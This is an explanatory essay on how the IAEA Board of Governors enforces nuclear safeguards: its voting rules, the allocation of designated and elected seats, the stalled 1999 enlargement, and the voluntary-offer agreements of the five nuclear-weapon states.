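# Great-power influence over the IAEA Board of Governors and the enforcement of nuclear safeguards

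## How does the IAEA decide that a state has broken the rules?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA, or the Agency) is an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna that promotes the peaceful use of nuclear technology and checks that states do not use it to make weapons. These checks, called safeguards, consist of accounting, inspection and laboratory analysis of nuclear material. When inspectors find something wrong, the Board of Governors (the Board), made up of 35 governments, makes the final decision. The Board can refer a case to the United Nations Security Council, which can impose sanctions. Because governments make the decision, critics have long charged that the most powerful ones arrange lenient treatment for themselves and their friends.

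### The treaty and the three organs

Most of the promises the Agency checks come from the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Nearly every state belongs to it, but India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. Parties without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and to let the Agency verify this. In return, they keep the right to civilian nuclear energy, and the five states the treaty recognises as having nuclear weapons (the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China, hereafter "the weapon states") promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The British think tank BASIC (2026) points out that the treaty has no comparable institutional mechanism for assessing the weapon states, which admit the Agency only to civilian sites they choose.

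The Agency is older than the treaty. Its founding charter, the Statute, entered into force in 1957. The Statute, reprinted in full in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), divides the Agency's work among three organs.

The General Conference is the yearly meeting of all member states, with one vote each. It approves the budget, elects 22 of the Board's 35 members (the outgoing Board picks the other 13) and may discuss anything within the Agency's remit. On breaches, it can do little more than make recommendations. Most of the Agency's reports to the United Nations need the Conference's approval, but the Statute explicitly exempts reports of non-compliance, which the Board sends on its own authority.

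The Board therefore matters far more than its size suggests, and governments have fought over its seats from the start. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026) recounts that it began with 23 members.

The third organ is the Secretariat, the Agency's staff, including the inspectors. The Board appoints a Director General to run it for a four-year term, with the approval of the General Conference. Staff may not take instructions from any government, and member states promise not to try to influence them. But the Director General also works "subject to the control of the Board", so he formally answers to its 35 member governments acting together, even though he is independent of each one individually.

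### What the inspectors may look at

Whether a state has broken the rules depends first on which agreements it has signed. A party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all nuclear material in all peaceful activities on the state's territory or under its control anywhere. The model for these agreements dates from 1972 and is usually called INFCIRC/153, after its document number. *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026) reproduces it along with the other models. The state keeps records of its nuclear material, and inspectors check them against their own counts, weights and samples.

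India, Israel and Pakistan instead have item-specific agreements, an older type from the 1960s. These cover only listed items, such as a reactor bought from abroad, its fuel and the plutonium that fuel yields. If a reprocessing plant (which separates plutonium from used fuel) is under safeguards only because some of the fuel in it is, the plant's owner and the Agency can agree that inspectors will stay in the storage area until that fuel moves. The Agency's conclusions are correspondingly narrow. For 2024 it stated that in these three countries the items "to which safeguards had been applied remained in peaceful activities", as Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reported. A state can run a weapons programme without breaching an item-specific agreement, so long as the programme uses none of the listed items. A good part of the unevenness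 in enforcement therefore comes from the agreements themselves, before the Board votes.

Until Iraq's hidden programme came to light in 1991, the usual view was that inspectors could verify only what a state had declared, even under a comprehensive agreement. The Board then concluded that existing agreements already entitled the Agency to check whether declarations were complete, and in 1997 it approved a model Additional Protocol to make such checks practical. The protocol is optional. A state that accepts one must describe every building on its nuclear sites, its uranium mines, its exports of specialised equipment and its plans for the next ten years. Inspectors can visit many more places, usually on 24 hours' notice (two hours if they are already on the site for another inspection), and can ask to take environmental samples at locations they choose. They may not check the declarations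 "mechanistically or systematically", so the Secretariat must use its judgement, for the first time in the process, to decide which places in which countries to visit.

If a state has no additional protocol, the Agency can still seek a special inspection of a place it cannot normally access, but it needs the state's agreement. If the state refuses, the dispute goes to the Board or to arbitration, unless the Board declares the matter urgent.

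The IAEA bases its inspection goals on the "significant quantity", roughly the amount of nuclear material from which one cannot rule out that a state could make a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kilograms for plutonium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium, and 75 kilograms of uranium-235 for low-enriched uranium, the kind ordinary reactors use. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, warns that these figures are not the minimum needed for a bomb. The model agreement does not set these or any other number of kilograms as the threshold for a breach.

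### From a swab to the Security Council

Suppose that inspectors take swabs at a workshop which a state never declared, and that the laboratory finds particles of enriched uranium.

The Secretariat starts by asking the state for an explanation, which may be innocent. *IAEA safeguards* (Carlson, 2022) lists misunderstanding, poor training and a weak national regulator among the ordinary reasons why states fail to declare things. It distinguishes discrepancies, which the state can readily clear up, from anomalies, which might indicate that material has been diverted to weapons or might prevent the Agency from reaching a conclusion. The Secretariat has settled some cases of undeclared material without involving the Board. Deciding whether an answer is good enough is a second point of judgement. It matters because a case that ends here never comes to a vote.

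If the state's answer is not good enough, Article XII.C of the Statute requires inspectors to report any breach they find to the Director General, who "shall thereupon transmit the report" to the Board. The text gives him no choice about forwarding the report, but he directs the staff who write it, so he has some say over when an open question becomes an alleged breach and how strongly they word it.

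Short of condemning the state, the Board can then ask for more cooperation. It can also decide, under paragraph 18 of the model agreement, that some action by the state is "essential and urgent" for verification, and call on the state to take it without delay. The Board used those words about Iran in November 2022 (IAEA, 2023). If the Board instead makes a finding of non-compliance, Article XII.C obliges it to call on the state to remedy "any non-compliance which it finds to have occurred", and to make a referral, which means reporting the matter to all members, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly.

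The Board must report a finding of non-compliance to the UN Security Council, but it is not obliged to make the finding. Article XII.C also sets no deadline for the report. The Board found Iran in non-compliance in June 2025. The Express Tribune's *IAEA reports Iran to UN Security Council* explains that reporting the breach to the Council took a separate resolution, which the Board passed only in September 2026.

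A second legal route does not require a finding that a state has broken the rules. Under Article III.B.4, the Agency must notify the Security Council when its work raises "questions that are within the competence of the Security Council", meaning questions of international peace and security. Both routes can apply to the same case. According to the Arms Control Association, the Board implicitly drew attention to the link between them when it made its formal finding on Iran in September 2005.

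### "Non-compliance" and "unable to verify"

Board resolutions often use two phrases that are easy to confuse. Non-compliance means that the state has breached its agreement. The other phrase, from paragraph 19 of the model agreement, applies when the Agency is "not able to verify that there has been no diversion" to weapons. In the case of the swabs, the Board might be unable to show that the uranium was for a bomb and also unable to rule it out.

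Paragraph 19 exists because its negotiators thought that proof of diversion would rarely be available. According to the negotiating history Carlson quotes, the paragraph is meant to let the Board act "even when it cannot reach a definitive finding of non-compliance". An older IAEA explanatory booklet likewise says that cases with and without such a finding go to the Security Council, and adds that the inability to verify may come from "technical or other circumstances". This matters for fairness because the Agency might lose track of material through no fault of the state.

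Under paragraph 19, the Board "may" report the state, which would naturally mean that it can also decline to. Carlson argues instead that the word confirms that strong suspicion can support a finding of non-compliance, and that once the Board has made that finding, it must report. His main evidence is a history that American participants in the negotiations prepared for a US government agency in 1984, though experts from other countries reviewed it. I find his account of the drafters' purpose persuasive, but the Board still has to decide whether the suspicion is strong enough.

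There is no agreed test for deciding whether a state has broken the rules. Carlson proposes the usual standard in international fact-finding, that diversion is more likely than not, and notes with some surprise that neither "diversion" nor "non-compliance" has an accepted definition. Paragraph 19 of the model agreement requires the Board to consider how much assurance inspections have provided and to give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it. This protects states from being condemned over minor breaches, but it also gives governments respectable grounds for leniency. The Board took it very seriously when South Korea in 2004 and Egypt in the years after 2005 were found to have left nuclear material or activities undeclared, but it did not find either state non-compliant. A state has little recourse against a finding under paragraph 19, because the model agreement's arbitration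 clause excludes disputes over such findings.

### Counting the votes

Each Board member has one vote, and none has a veto. Under Article VI.E of the Statute, a simple majority of members "present and voting" decides most questions, including findings of non-compliance and referrals. Decisions on the amount of the budget require a two-thirds majority, and the Board can vote by simple majority to apply the two-thirds rule to other kinds of question. The General Conference needs a two-thirds majority to decide financial questions, amend the Statute or suspend a member.

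The Statute leaves "present and voting" undefined. UN bodies ordinarily count only yes and no votes, so an abstention drops out of the sum. Take an invented vote on a finding against some state, with all 35 members in the room:

| Abstentions | Votes that count | Needed for a simple majority | Needed for two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 | 18 | 24 |
| 5 | 30 | 16 | 20 |
| 11 | 24 | 13 | 16 |
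| 15 | 20 | 11 | 14 |

If 14 members vote yes, 10 vote no and 11 abstain, the finding passes with the support of 40 per cent of the Board. If the 11 abstaining members had to vote and eight of them voted no, it would fail by 17 to 18.

A powerful sponsor can therefore ask for an abstention instead of a yes vote, which a government may agree to even if it cannot support the resolution in public. Changing a no to an abstention narrows the gap between the two sides by one vote, while changing it to a yes narrows it by two. Absences have a different effect because the quorum is two-thirds of all members, or 24. Twelve absences would prevent any decision, while twelve abstentions would only lower the number of yes votes needed to 12.

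### One vote that can stop everything

Each member of the IAEA Board has an equal vote, including Russia and China. The resolution that reported Iran to the UN Security Council in September 2026 passed with 23 votes in favour, three against and eight abstentions, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Russia, China and Niger voted against.

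In the Security Council, a single permanent member can block sanctions. The Council has 15 members, and a decision of substance, such as sanctions, needs nine votes in favour and no vote against from any of the five permanent members, which are also the weapon states. If 14 members voted for sanctions on the invented state and the fifteenth, a permanent member, voted against, the sanctions would fail, though they would pass if it abstained. A referral doesn't oblige the Council to act, so a state that is friendly with a permanent member can reasonably expect protection there, even after losing the Board vote by a wide margin.

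The Agency would then have only its own remedies. If the state fails to correct the violation within a reasonable time, the Board can cut off technical assistance and call for the return of materials and equipment the state received through the Agency. It can also recommend that the General Conference suspend the state's membership rights, which takes a two-thirds vote. These measures hurt a country that depends on the Agency's help much more than one with its own uranium, its own engineers and a protector on the Council.

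## Who sits on the Board, and why do the same states stay?

Each year the outgoing Board fills 13 "designated" seats, nearly always with the same countries. The General Conference elects the other 22 members, who have to step down after two years. Both rules come from Article VI of the Statute. Governments began arguing about them before the Agency existed, and Mayhew has traced the argument through the IAEA's archives from 1955 to 2026.

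### How the seats are shared out

The outgoing Board first designates the ten members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", a test that includes producing source materials, chiefly uranium. It then considers eight areas: North America, Latin America, Western Europe, Eastern Europe, Africa, the Middle East and South Asia, South East Asia and the Pacific, and the Far East. If an area has no country among the ten, the Board adds that area's most advanced member. In practice it adds one member each from Latin America, Africa, and South East Asia and the Pacific, bringing the total to 13.

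The General Conference fills 20 of the elected seats by a fixed quota: five for Latin America, four each for Western Europe and Africa, three for Eastern Europe, two for the Middle East and South Asia combined, one for the Far East, and one for South East Asia and the Pacific. Two more seats move between neighbouring areas. North America has no elected seat and has little need for one, since the United States and Canada are both designated members.

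For 2025–26 the Board designated Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, France, Germany, India, Japan, the Netherlands, Russia, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to the IAEA's *Election of Members of the Board of Governors* (2025). A year later Argentina and Italy took the places of Brazil and the Netherlands. The General Conference chose 11 of the current elected members in September 2025, as the IAEA (2025) announced, and the other 11 on 17 September 2026, whose names appear in Yicai's *国际原子能机构新增11个理事会成员国* (2026), a Chinese news report. The Board for 2026–27 is therefore:

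| Area | Designated | Elected 2025–27 | Elected 2026–28 | Seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | Canada, United States | – | – | 2 |
| Latin America | Argentina | Chile, Peru | Brazil, Honduras, Mexico | 6 |
| Western Europe | France, Germany, Italy, United Kingdom | Belgium, Portugal | Greece, Sweden | 8 |
| Eastern Europe | Russia | Lithuania, Romania | Slovakia | 4 |
| Africa | South Africa | Niger, Togo | Angola, Nigeria | 5 |
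| Middle East and South Asia | India | Jordan, Saudi Arabia | Kuwait | 4 |
| South East Asia and the Pacific | Australia | – | Malaysia, New Zealand | 3 |
| Far East | China, Japan | Philippines | – | 3 |

The ban on a second term applies only to elected seats, so a country that qualifies for both elected and designated seats can alternate between them and never leave the Board. Argentina and Italy won elected seats in 2024 (IAEA, 2024) and moved straight into designated ones when their terms ended. Brazil moved from a designated seat to an elected one. Argentina and Brazil have long split the two kinds of seat between them. Brazil was the designated member in 1957, Argentina in 1963 and Brazil again in 1973, and each time the other country held an elected seat.

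Most states have no such option. Romania, which runs a nuclear power station, returned to the Board in 2025 after 15 years away, according to Romania Insider's *Romania elected to IAEA Board of Governors for first time since 2010* (2025).

Ten countries held the main group of designated seats in 1957: the United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, France, Canada, Brazil, South Africa, India, Australia and Japan. All ten are on the Board in 2026–27, with Russia in the Soviet Union's place. South Africa lost its seat in 1977, when the Board designated Egypt instead, although apartheid South Africa had the more advanced nuclear industry. It regained the seat only after apartheid ended. A majority of the Board can therefore drop a designated member for political reasons, even if that member meets the technical test, but it has rarely wanted to.

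### What 13 seats are worth in a vote

If all 35 Board members voted, the 13 designated states would need the support of five elected members to pass a finding of non-compliance. The designated states also seldom agree among themselves, since they include the United States, Russia, China and India.

Alliances matter more than whether a seat is designated or elected. NATO members hold 13 of the 35 seats in 2026–27, including some of each type. Australia, Japan and New Zealand bring the total to 16, so Western governments need two more votes for a majority if every member votes, and possibly none if several others abstain.

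A minority has more power over the budget and other questions that need a two-thirds majority, because 12 votes against are enough to defeat a proposal when every member votes. Belgium said openly in 1985 that no plan to enlarge the Board had any chance unless it preserved the "blocking third".

The main advantage of a designated seat is continuity. A safeguards dispute can last for decades, as the one over Iran has, but an elected member serves a term of only two years. The five weapon states stay on the Board throughout. Their diplomats know what the Board decided and promised in earlier cases, while a government newly elected to the Board has to learn this during the dispute.

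### Twelve negotiators and eleven seats

In 1955 the United States circulated its first draft of the Statute, which proposed a Board of 16. Five seats would go to the leading contributors of nuclear material and technical help, five to other producers, and six to elected members. Israel commented that no major international organisation chose its governing body by "so tortuous a method".

Twelve states met in Washington in 1956 to revise the draft: Australia, Belgium, Brazil, Canada, Czechoslovakia, France, India, Portugal, South Africa, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. Most accepted that the biggest contributors should have assured seats. The additional seats for uranium producers were more controversial. Burma feared a monopoly, and Denmark saw a new division of nations into unequal groups. Belgium, which controlled much of the world's uranium through its colony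 in the Congo, replied that producers had a right to representation because the Agency could not exist without them.

India's delegate made the sharpest protest, saying that a few industrial countries were likely to dominate the Board and that this would create "a colonial situation as bad or worse than any" the world had known. But India also proposed dividing the world into eight areas, and the group adopted its scheme almost unchanged. India got a designated seat on the first Board as the most advanced state in South Asia, and it holds one today. By 1969 its delegates were praising the mixture of geography and technical standing that had given it a seat.

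Eleven of the 12 negotiating states received designated seats on the first Board, according to a comparison of the list of negotiators with the Board membership printed in Mayhew. The exception was Belgium, one of four producers named in the Statute to take turns in two further seats. When 86 states met in New York that autumn to approve the text, the negotiators resisted changes to what they called a "delicate balance", and proposals to guarantee more seats for Africa and the Middle East failed.

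The states that wrote the rule thus chose a criterion that suited them well. The rule was still defensible, because in 1956 these were mostly the countries with the uranium, the reactors and the scientists, and an agency without them would have had very little to share or inspect. But reform has been difficult ever since, because any change to Article VI needs support from governments that benefit from the current rule.

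### The Board grows, but more slowly than the Agency

Designated members had an outright majority on the first Board, although three of their seats rotated.

| Board from | Designated | Elected | Total | Designated share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 13 | 10 | 23 | 57% |
| 1963 | 13 | 12 | 25 | 52% |
| 1973 | 12 | 22 | 34 | 35% |
| 1984 | 13 | 22 | 35 | 37% |
| 1999 amendment (not in force) | 18 | 25 | 43 | 42% |

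The Board was first enlarged after what several governments saw as a broken promise. According to South Africa, the Washington negotiators had made a gentlemen's agreement that one of three floating seats would go to Africa and the Middle East. In 1957 the General Conference passed over Morocco, that area's second candidate, and African governments felt cheated.

The Soviet Union used the dispute to attack the whole arrangement. In 1961 it complained of an "automatic voting majority" for the Western powers and their allies, and suggested giving a third of the Board each to socialist, capitalist and neutral countries. The complaint had some basis, since the Soviet bloc held three of the 23 seats on the first Board, while NATO members held seven and other US allies such as Australia, Japan and South Korea held several more. But the Soviet Union never formally proposed its plan. The plan was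 also partial to the Soviet bloc, which would have had as many seats as all the neutral states together.

The Board settled for two more elected seats. The General Conference approved them in October 1961 and, at the same session, again elected no African country to the Board. India's governor called this "somewhat amazing, to put it mildly". As a stopgap, the Board invited Ghana and Tunisia to attend without a vote, which some members described as second-class membership.

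The second enlargement came with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because the states that would have to accept full inspection wanted more say in the body that would judge them. A committee of the whole Board considered eight plans between 1969 and 1970. During these talks, the United States acknowledged that the existing system produced "11 de facto permanent members". Pakistan proposed that, if there had to be permanent seats, only the nuclear-weapon states should have them. The proposal found little support. The Statute still does not mention nuclear weapons as a qualification for a seat, although all five nuclear-weapon states have designated seats.

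In 1970 the General Conference adopted a Western-backed plan by 54 votes to nine, with 13 abstentions. The plan added ten elected seats, made Africa a separate area and abolished the rotating seats for producers. It also increased the number of seats for the most technically advanced states, and West Germany and Italy were designated members by 1973. Developing countries and industrial Western Europe both gained substantially from the changes.

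The two kinds of seat were treated most differently in 1984. African, Middle Eastern and South Asian states had been asking for more elected seats since 1977, when they pointed out that Africa had 25 of the Agency's 109 members but only 15 per cent of the Board. Pakistan had calculated that countries in these areas waited more than nine years for a turn, against less than six elsewhere. When the United States replied that technical advancement and financial support should count as well as geography, Bangladesh remarked that the United States had discovered a new definition of equitable distribution. Years of consultation produced no agreement. Then China joined the Agency, and the Board agreed unanimously, without discussion, to recommend a tenth seat for the most advanced states. At the same meeting, Canada questioned whether it was proper to reopen the matter of elected seats so soon after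 adding a designated one. China took its seat that year, six years before the amendment creating it entered into force.

The Board has not grown since. It seated 23 of about 60 members in 1957 and 34 of 103 in 1973. Timor-Leste became the Agency's 182nd member in September 2026 (allAfrica, *Southern Africa*, 2026), and fewer than one in five members now has a seat.

### Nobody has agreed what "most advanced" means

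The Statute does not say how to measure advancement in nuclear technology. A working group tried to do so in 1988, using six possible criteria for dividing the seats between areas: number of member states, population, nuclear power, research capacity, uranium production and assessed payments to the Agency. It concluded that looking for a single ideal factor was futile.

Governments tried again in the 1990s. The Philippines suggested limiting the Board to parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty or a comparable regime, which would have put India's seat in doubt. The consultative group could not agree on any criterion and recommended keeping the existing practice for the time being, according to the IAEA's *Amendment of Article VI of the Statute* (1995).

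An expert group then produced a long list of indicators, which the IAEA's *Article VI of the Statute* (1997) reproduces. It covers reactors, nuclear fuel production, safety, research, medical and agricultural uses, and help to other countries. It has five measures for power reactors alone, including the number of reactors, their capacity per person and nuclear power's share of the total. The ranking would depend on the measure, since the United States has the most reactors but France gets a much larger share of its electricity from them. The experts broadly supported the indicators but could not agree how much weight to give each one, so the list could not be used to rank countries.

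They also put question marks beside two items, financial contributions and a state's record on safeguards and non-proliferation, to show that opinion was divided on including them. That record covered whether the state had joined the treaty and accepted comprehensive safeguards. Governments therefore could not agree that states should accept these obligations before judging other countries' compliance. Mayhew knows of no comparable attempt since. The outgoing Board, which includes the designated members themselves, still decides which states are most advanced.

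### Why the 1999 amendment is stuck

In 1999, after 22 years of talks about the elected seats, the General Conference approved expanding the Board to 43 members, 18 designated and 25 elected. The expansion would give more countries a place, but five of the eight new seats would be designated, which would partly reverse the shift towards elected members since 1957.

Two conditions have kept the amendment from taking effect. The first is that two-thirds of the Agency's members must formally accept it. By 2025, 68 had done so and 120 were needed. The number needed depends on total membership. It was 96 in 2007 and is now 122, with 182 members. Acceptances rose from 60 to 68 between 2017 and 2025, or one a year, while the number needed has risen slightly faster on average since 2007, so at these rates the amendment will never enter into force.

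The second condition is a list that assigns every member state to one of the eight areas. The Board must adopt the list, and the General Conference must then confirm it by 90 per cent of those present and voting. If 150 states voted, 16 could block it.

Israel is the hardest state to assign to an area. In 1997 the Board's chairman proposed a list based on geographical proximity, which put Israel in the Middle East and South Asia. The following year Kuwait, writing for the Arab members, said they could accept any solution that did not include Israel in that area before a comprehensive peace. The compromise that met their concerns included the 90 per cent threshold and a rule that any later change to the list would need consensus within the areas affected. The Agency has enough Arab member states to defeat a list they oppose. A more recent informal paper assigned Israel to Western Europe instead,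 but that idea has made no progress either. Some governments told Mayhew that even the existence of a draft list would be too sensitive to admit, and others said there were several drafts.

Other countries besides Israel are affected. In September 2026, twelve members belonged to no area and so could not stand for an elected seat. The Secretariat cannot assign them to an area, and the existing groups do not have to admit them. Kazakhstan, the world's largest uranium producer, spent some 30 years trying to join a group. In 2025 it put pressure on the Far East group by announcing that it would run against the Philippines for the group's seat. After hurried bargaining on the floor of the General Conference, the group agreed to admit Kazakhstan unless somebody objected by November, and nobody did. Most of the 12 states still outside have not accepted the 1999 amendment, even though it would require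 that each of them be given a place in an area.

When critics ask for a different Board, its defenders can point to this amendment. The United States did so in 2019, calling the 1999 resolution the appropriate way to change the Board's composition. That is legally correct, but in practice it lets the present members keep their seats.

### Are permanent seats justified?

Supporters of designated seats make three arguments. The first is that the Board approves inspection agreements and weighs technical findings, so it needs members who understand enrichment and reprocessing plants, and the countries that run these plants have the specialists. The second is that a few states supply most of the Agency's money and technology and might lose interest in it without a guaranteed seat. The third is that a smaller Board is more efficient. In the 1980s the United States warned that a Board of 44 would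 find it harder to reach consensus, cost more and put a heavier burden on its chair.

These arguments vary in strength. Efficiency is a reason to keep the Board small, but a Board of 35 elected members could be just as efficient. Expertise is a better reason for designated seats, although it also favours countries with large nuclear industries, and those countries have commercial and strategic interests in the cases they judge. Continuity is a benefit, but the governments that enjoy it have not always wanted it for others. In 1977, developing countries proposed allowing elected members to seek immediate re-election, and the United States and Canada opposed the change. The Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries, answered that no other international organisation banned immediate re-election.

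Iran has complained since 2015 of the "self-perpetuating, quasi-permanent membership" of technologically advanced states. The membership lists since 1957 show that this description is accurate, although Iran has an obvious interest in discrediting a Board that has repeatedly censured it.

It is less clear that electing every Board member would be fairer. Regional groups usually agree whose turn it is, so the General Conference has little choice in many elections. One of these groups finally admitted Kazakhstan after three decades. The General Conference, in which every member has a vote, left African candidates without a seat in 1961 and again in 1962.

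## Why are the weapon states exempt from full safeguards?

All five weapon states sit on the Board every year and help judge whether other countries have kept their safeguards agreements. None of the five has to accept the same kind of agreement, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires it only of parties without nuclear weapons. The weapon states have since admitted inspectors by choice and on their own terms.

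### Two classes of state

Article IX of the treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, France and China had all done so, with China the last, in 1964. India first tested a device in 1974, so it could join only as a state without nuclear weapons and would have to give up its weapons.

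Article III makes comprehensive safeguards compulsory for the parties without nuclear weapons. The weapon states' duty under the article is not to supply nuclear material or specialised equipment to a state without nuclear weapons unless safeguards will apply there. A reactor that Russia builds in Turkey is therefore subject to Agency inspection, while one of the same design in Russia need not be.

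Under the treaty, the weapon states are exempt from full safeguards because Article III safeguards verify a promise not to make nuclear weapons, and those states never made that promise.

The arrangement is in some tension with the Agency's older Statute, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). Article IV.C bases the Agency on "the sovereign equality of all its members". But under the Statute, joining the Agency never obliged a country to open its own industry to inspection. The Statute lets the Agency apply safeguards "at the request of a State" to any of that state's nuclear activities, which later gave the weapon states a legal basis for accepting safeguards voluntarily.

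### West Germany and Japan object

In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in Geneva. They left Article III blank because they had not settled who would inspect whom.

Some of the strongest objections came from America's allies. West Germany, Japan and Italy had large plans for nuclear power and hoped to export reactors and fuel. Their industries feared that foreign inspectors would pass trade secrets to competitors, and that visits would interrupt production and cost money. American and British firms, which sold to the same customers, would face neither problem. Japan also suspected that West Germany and its neighbours would in effect be allowed to inspect themselves through Euratom, their existing regional inspectorate. Wounded pride played a part too. Konrad Adenauer, the former West German chancellor, called the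 treaty a "Morgenthau Plan squared", after the wartime American proposal to dismantle German industry.

President Lyndon Johnson replied on 2 December 1967, the 25th anniversary of the first controlled chain reaction. He said the United States was not asking any country to accept safeguards that it would not accept itself. He offered to let the Agency inspect all American nuclear activities except those with "direct national security significance", once inspection under the treaty began. The United Kingdom made a similar offer two days later, but the Soviet Union did not make one until 1982.

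The objectors also won changes to the text. Article III requires safeguards to avoid hampering a country's economic or technological development, and the preamble favours the use of instruments at "certain strategic points". West Germany had promoted this approach to keep inspectors from moving freely through plants.

Even so, West Germany did not ratify the treaty until 1975, nor Japan until 1976. The American agreement with the Agency took effect only in December 1980, so Johnson's offer helped win over the allies years before inspectors could use it.

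### Inside a voluntary-offer agreement

The American agreement is based on Johnson's formula. Article 1 opens all nuclear facilities in the United States to safeguards, except those associated with activities of direct national security significance. The United States alone decides which facilities qualify for this exception. It gives the Agency a list of the remaining facilities and may add or remove entries "as it deems appropriate". The Agency has no procedure for challenging an omission.

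Under Article 2, the Agency chooses which facilities on the list to safeguard. Its choice must not put one American company at a disadvantage to a similar one, a concern similar to those in the commercial dispute of the 1960s. At the chosen facilities, the routine is similar to that under a comprehensive agreement. A protocol also lets the Agency ask other listed facilities for accounting reports without sending inspectors.

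The largest difference is that the United States can take material out of an inspected facility, or take the facility off the list, without permission, as long as it notifies the Agency in advance. Under a comprehensive agreement, safeguards on nuclear material normally end only when the material has been used up, diluted until it is no longer usable, or sent out of the country.

The Agency's yearly conclusion reflects this. For 2024, Nuclear Engineering International reported, the Agency found that the material it had inspected in the five states was either still in civilian use or "withdrawn from safeguards as provided for in the agreements". That finding would still be true if one of the five had withdrawn plutonium in line with its agreement and made it into warheads the next day.

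The five agreements differ mainly in how much each state puts on offer:

| State | Agreement in force | What the state offers | Additional Protocol in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 1978; new agreement from end of 2020 | Civilian facilities, with exclusions for national security | 2004; new protocol from end of 2020 |
| United States | 1980 | All facilities without direct national security significance | 2009 |
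| France | 1981 | Material that France designates, in facilities it designates | 2004 |
| Russia | 1985, as the Soviet Union | Peaceful facilities that Russia designates | 2007 |
| China | 1989 | Peaceful facilities that China designates | 2002 |

The United States and Britain offer their whole civilian nuclear industry for safeguards, apart from what they choose to exclude, while France, Russia and China offer only what they choose to include. France and China signed their safeguards agreements before they joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992. Britain needed a new agreement because Euratom, which it was leaving, was a party to the old one. Euratom still inspects France's civilian nuclear material, so French plants receive more inspections than the table suggests, though the additional ones are not the Agency's.

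All five weapon states have also accepted an Additional Protocol. In June 2025 the IAEA counted 144 states with one in force, made up of 138 states with comprehensive safeguards agreements, the five weapon states and India. The American protocol follows the model text but excludes anything that would give inspectors access to national security activities. The other four weapon states mainly promise information about exports and joint projects that could help the Agency find hidden nuclear work in countries without nuclear weapons.

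The Agency inspects few of the facilities that the five weapon states offer for safeguards. The United States has listed well over 200 facilities, but inspectors have usually worked at only a handful of sites across all five countries. These have included a store of surplus weapons plutonium at Savannah River in South Carolina, plutonium stores at Sellafield in England, and a reserve of reactor fuel at Angarsk in Siberia. Worldwide, inspectors carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field at over 1,300 facilities in 2024.

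### What would full inspection achieve?

Defenders of the exemption point out that inspection cannot prevent diversion in states that may lawfully have nuclear weapons. If 8 kilograms of plutonium went missing from a Japanese plant, the Board would have to consider whether Japan was building its first bomb. The same loss in France would be a serious accounting failure but would hardly change the military balance, because France already has warheads and a military stock that inspectors never see.

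The other argument for the exemption is cost. More than half of the world's operating power reactors are in the five weapon states. The Agency would have to roughly double its reactor inspections to cover them all as it covers reactors elsewhere, and its budget needs a two-thirds majority on the Board. Inspecting reactors in places like Illinois would also leave inspectors less time for countries whose intentions are in doubt.

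This is a convincing account of where inspectors are most useful, but it does not address the 1960s complaint about the burden on industry. A German fuel plant had to receive inspectors regularly, while its American competitor might never see one, because the Agency could not afford to take up Johnson's offer in full. The commercial damage seems to have been smaller than the objectors feared. West Germany agreed to sell Brazil a complete nuclear industry, including enrichment and reprocessing technology, in the same year it ratified the treaty.

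Critics also tie the exemption to disarmament. The weapon states are exempt from full safeguards because their arsenals are lawful, but under Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty they are supposed to negotiate those arsenals away. American and Russian stockpiles have fallen far since the Cold War. But the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range weapons expired in February 2026, while the Non-Proliferation Treaty was extended indefinitely in 1995. Many governments accepted the exemption as part of a transition, and it has now lasted more than half a century.

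A more practical objection is that nobody checks whether the weapon states are producing new material for bombs. In 1993 the UN General Assembly called for a treaty banning such production, but negotiations have made no progress. Civilian and military nuclear work can also overlap. The Watts Bar power station in Tennessee sells electricity to the public and produces tritium, a form of hydrogen that boosts the explosive power of American warheads.

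Full safeguards on the weapon states' civilian plants could not disarm anyone, but they could show that those plants were not adding plutonium or enriched uranium to the arsenals, which weakens the claim that inspection would achieve nothing. Between 1996 and 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA developed ways to verify surplus warhead material without revealing how the warheads worked. The two governments never put these methods into operation, and their reluctance was a bigger obstacle than the technology.

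### Submarine fuel

States without nuclear weapons also have one exemption from safeguards. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids them nuclear explosives but not every military use of nuclear energy, so they may use it to power submarines. Article III requires safeguards only on peaceful activities, so they do not cover the fuel in a submarine's reactor.

*Naval Nuclear Propulsion* (Rauf, 2025) attributes this gap mainly to Italy and West Germany, two of the countries that had complained most about inspection. They intervened during the treaty negotiations in 1967 and 1968, and again when the Agency drew up its model safeguards agreement in the early 1970s.

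Under paragraph 14 of the model agreement, a state that wants to take nuclear material out of safeguards for a non-peaceful use must first tell the Agency what it intends to do. It must confirm that the use will not break any earlier promise to keep the material in peaceful activities, and that it will not make the material into explosives while safeguards are off. The state and the Agency then agree on an arrangement that identifies, as far as possible, the period or circumstances in which ordinary safeguards will not apply. The state must keep the Agency informed of the total quantity and composition of the material, and safeguards resume as soon as the material returns to peaceful use.

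The Agency's consent covers timing, procedure and reporting. Paragraph 14 states that this consent does not involve approval or classified knowledge of the military activity. The Agency can therefore insist on good reporting, but it has little basis for refusing an arrangement because a navy does not need the submarines or its government seems untrustworthy.

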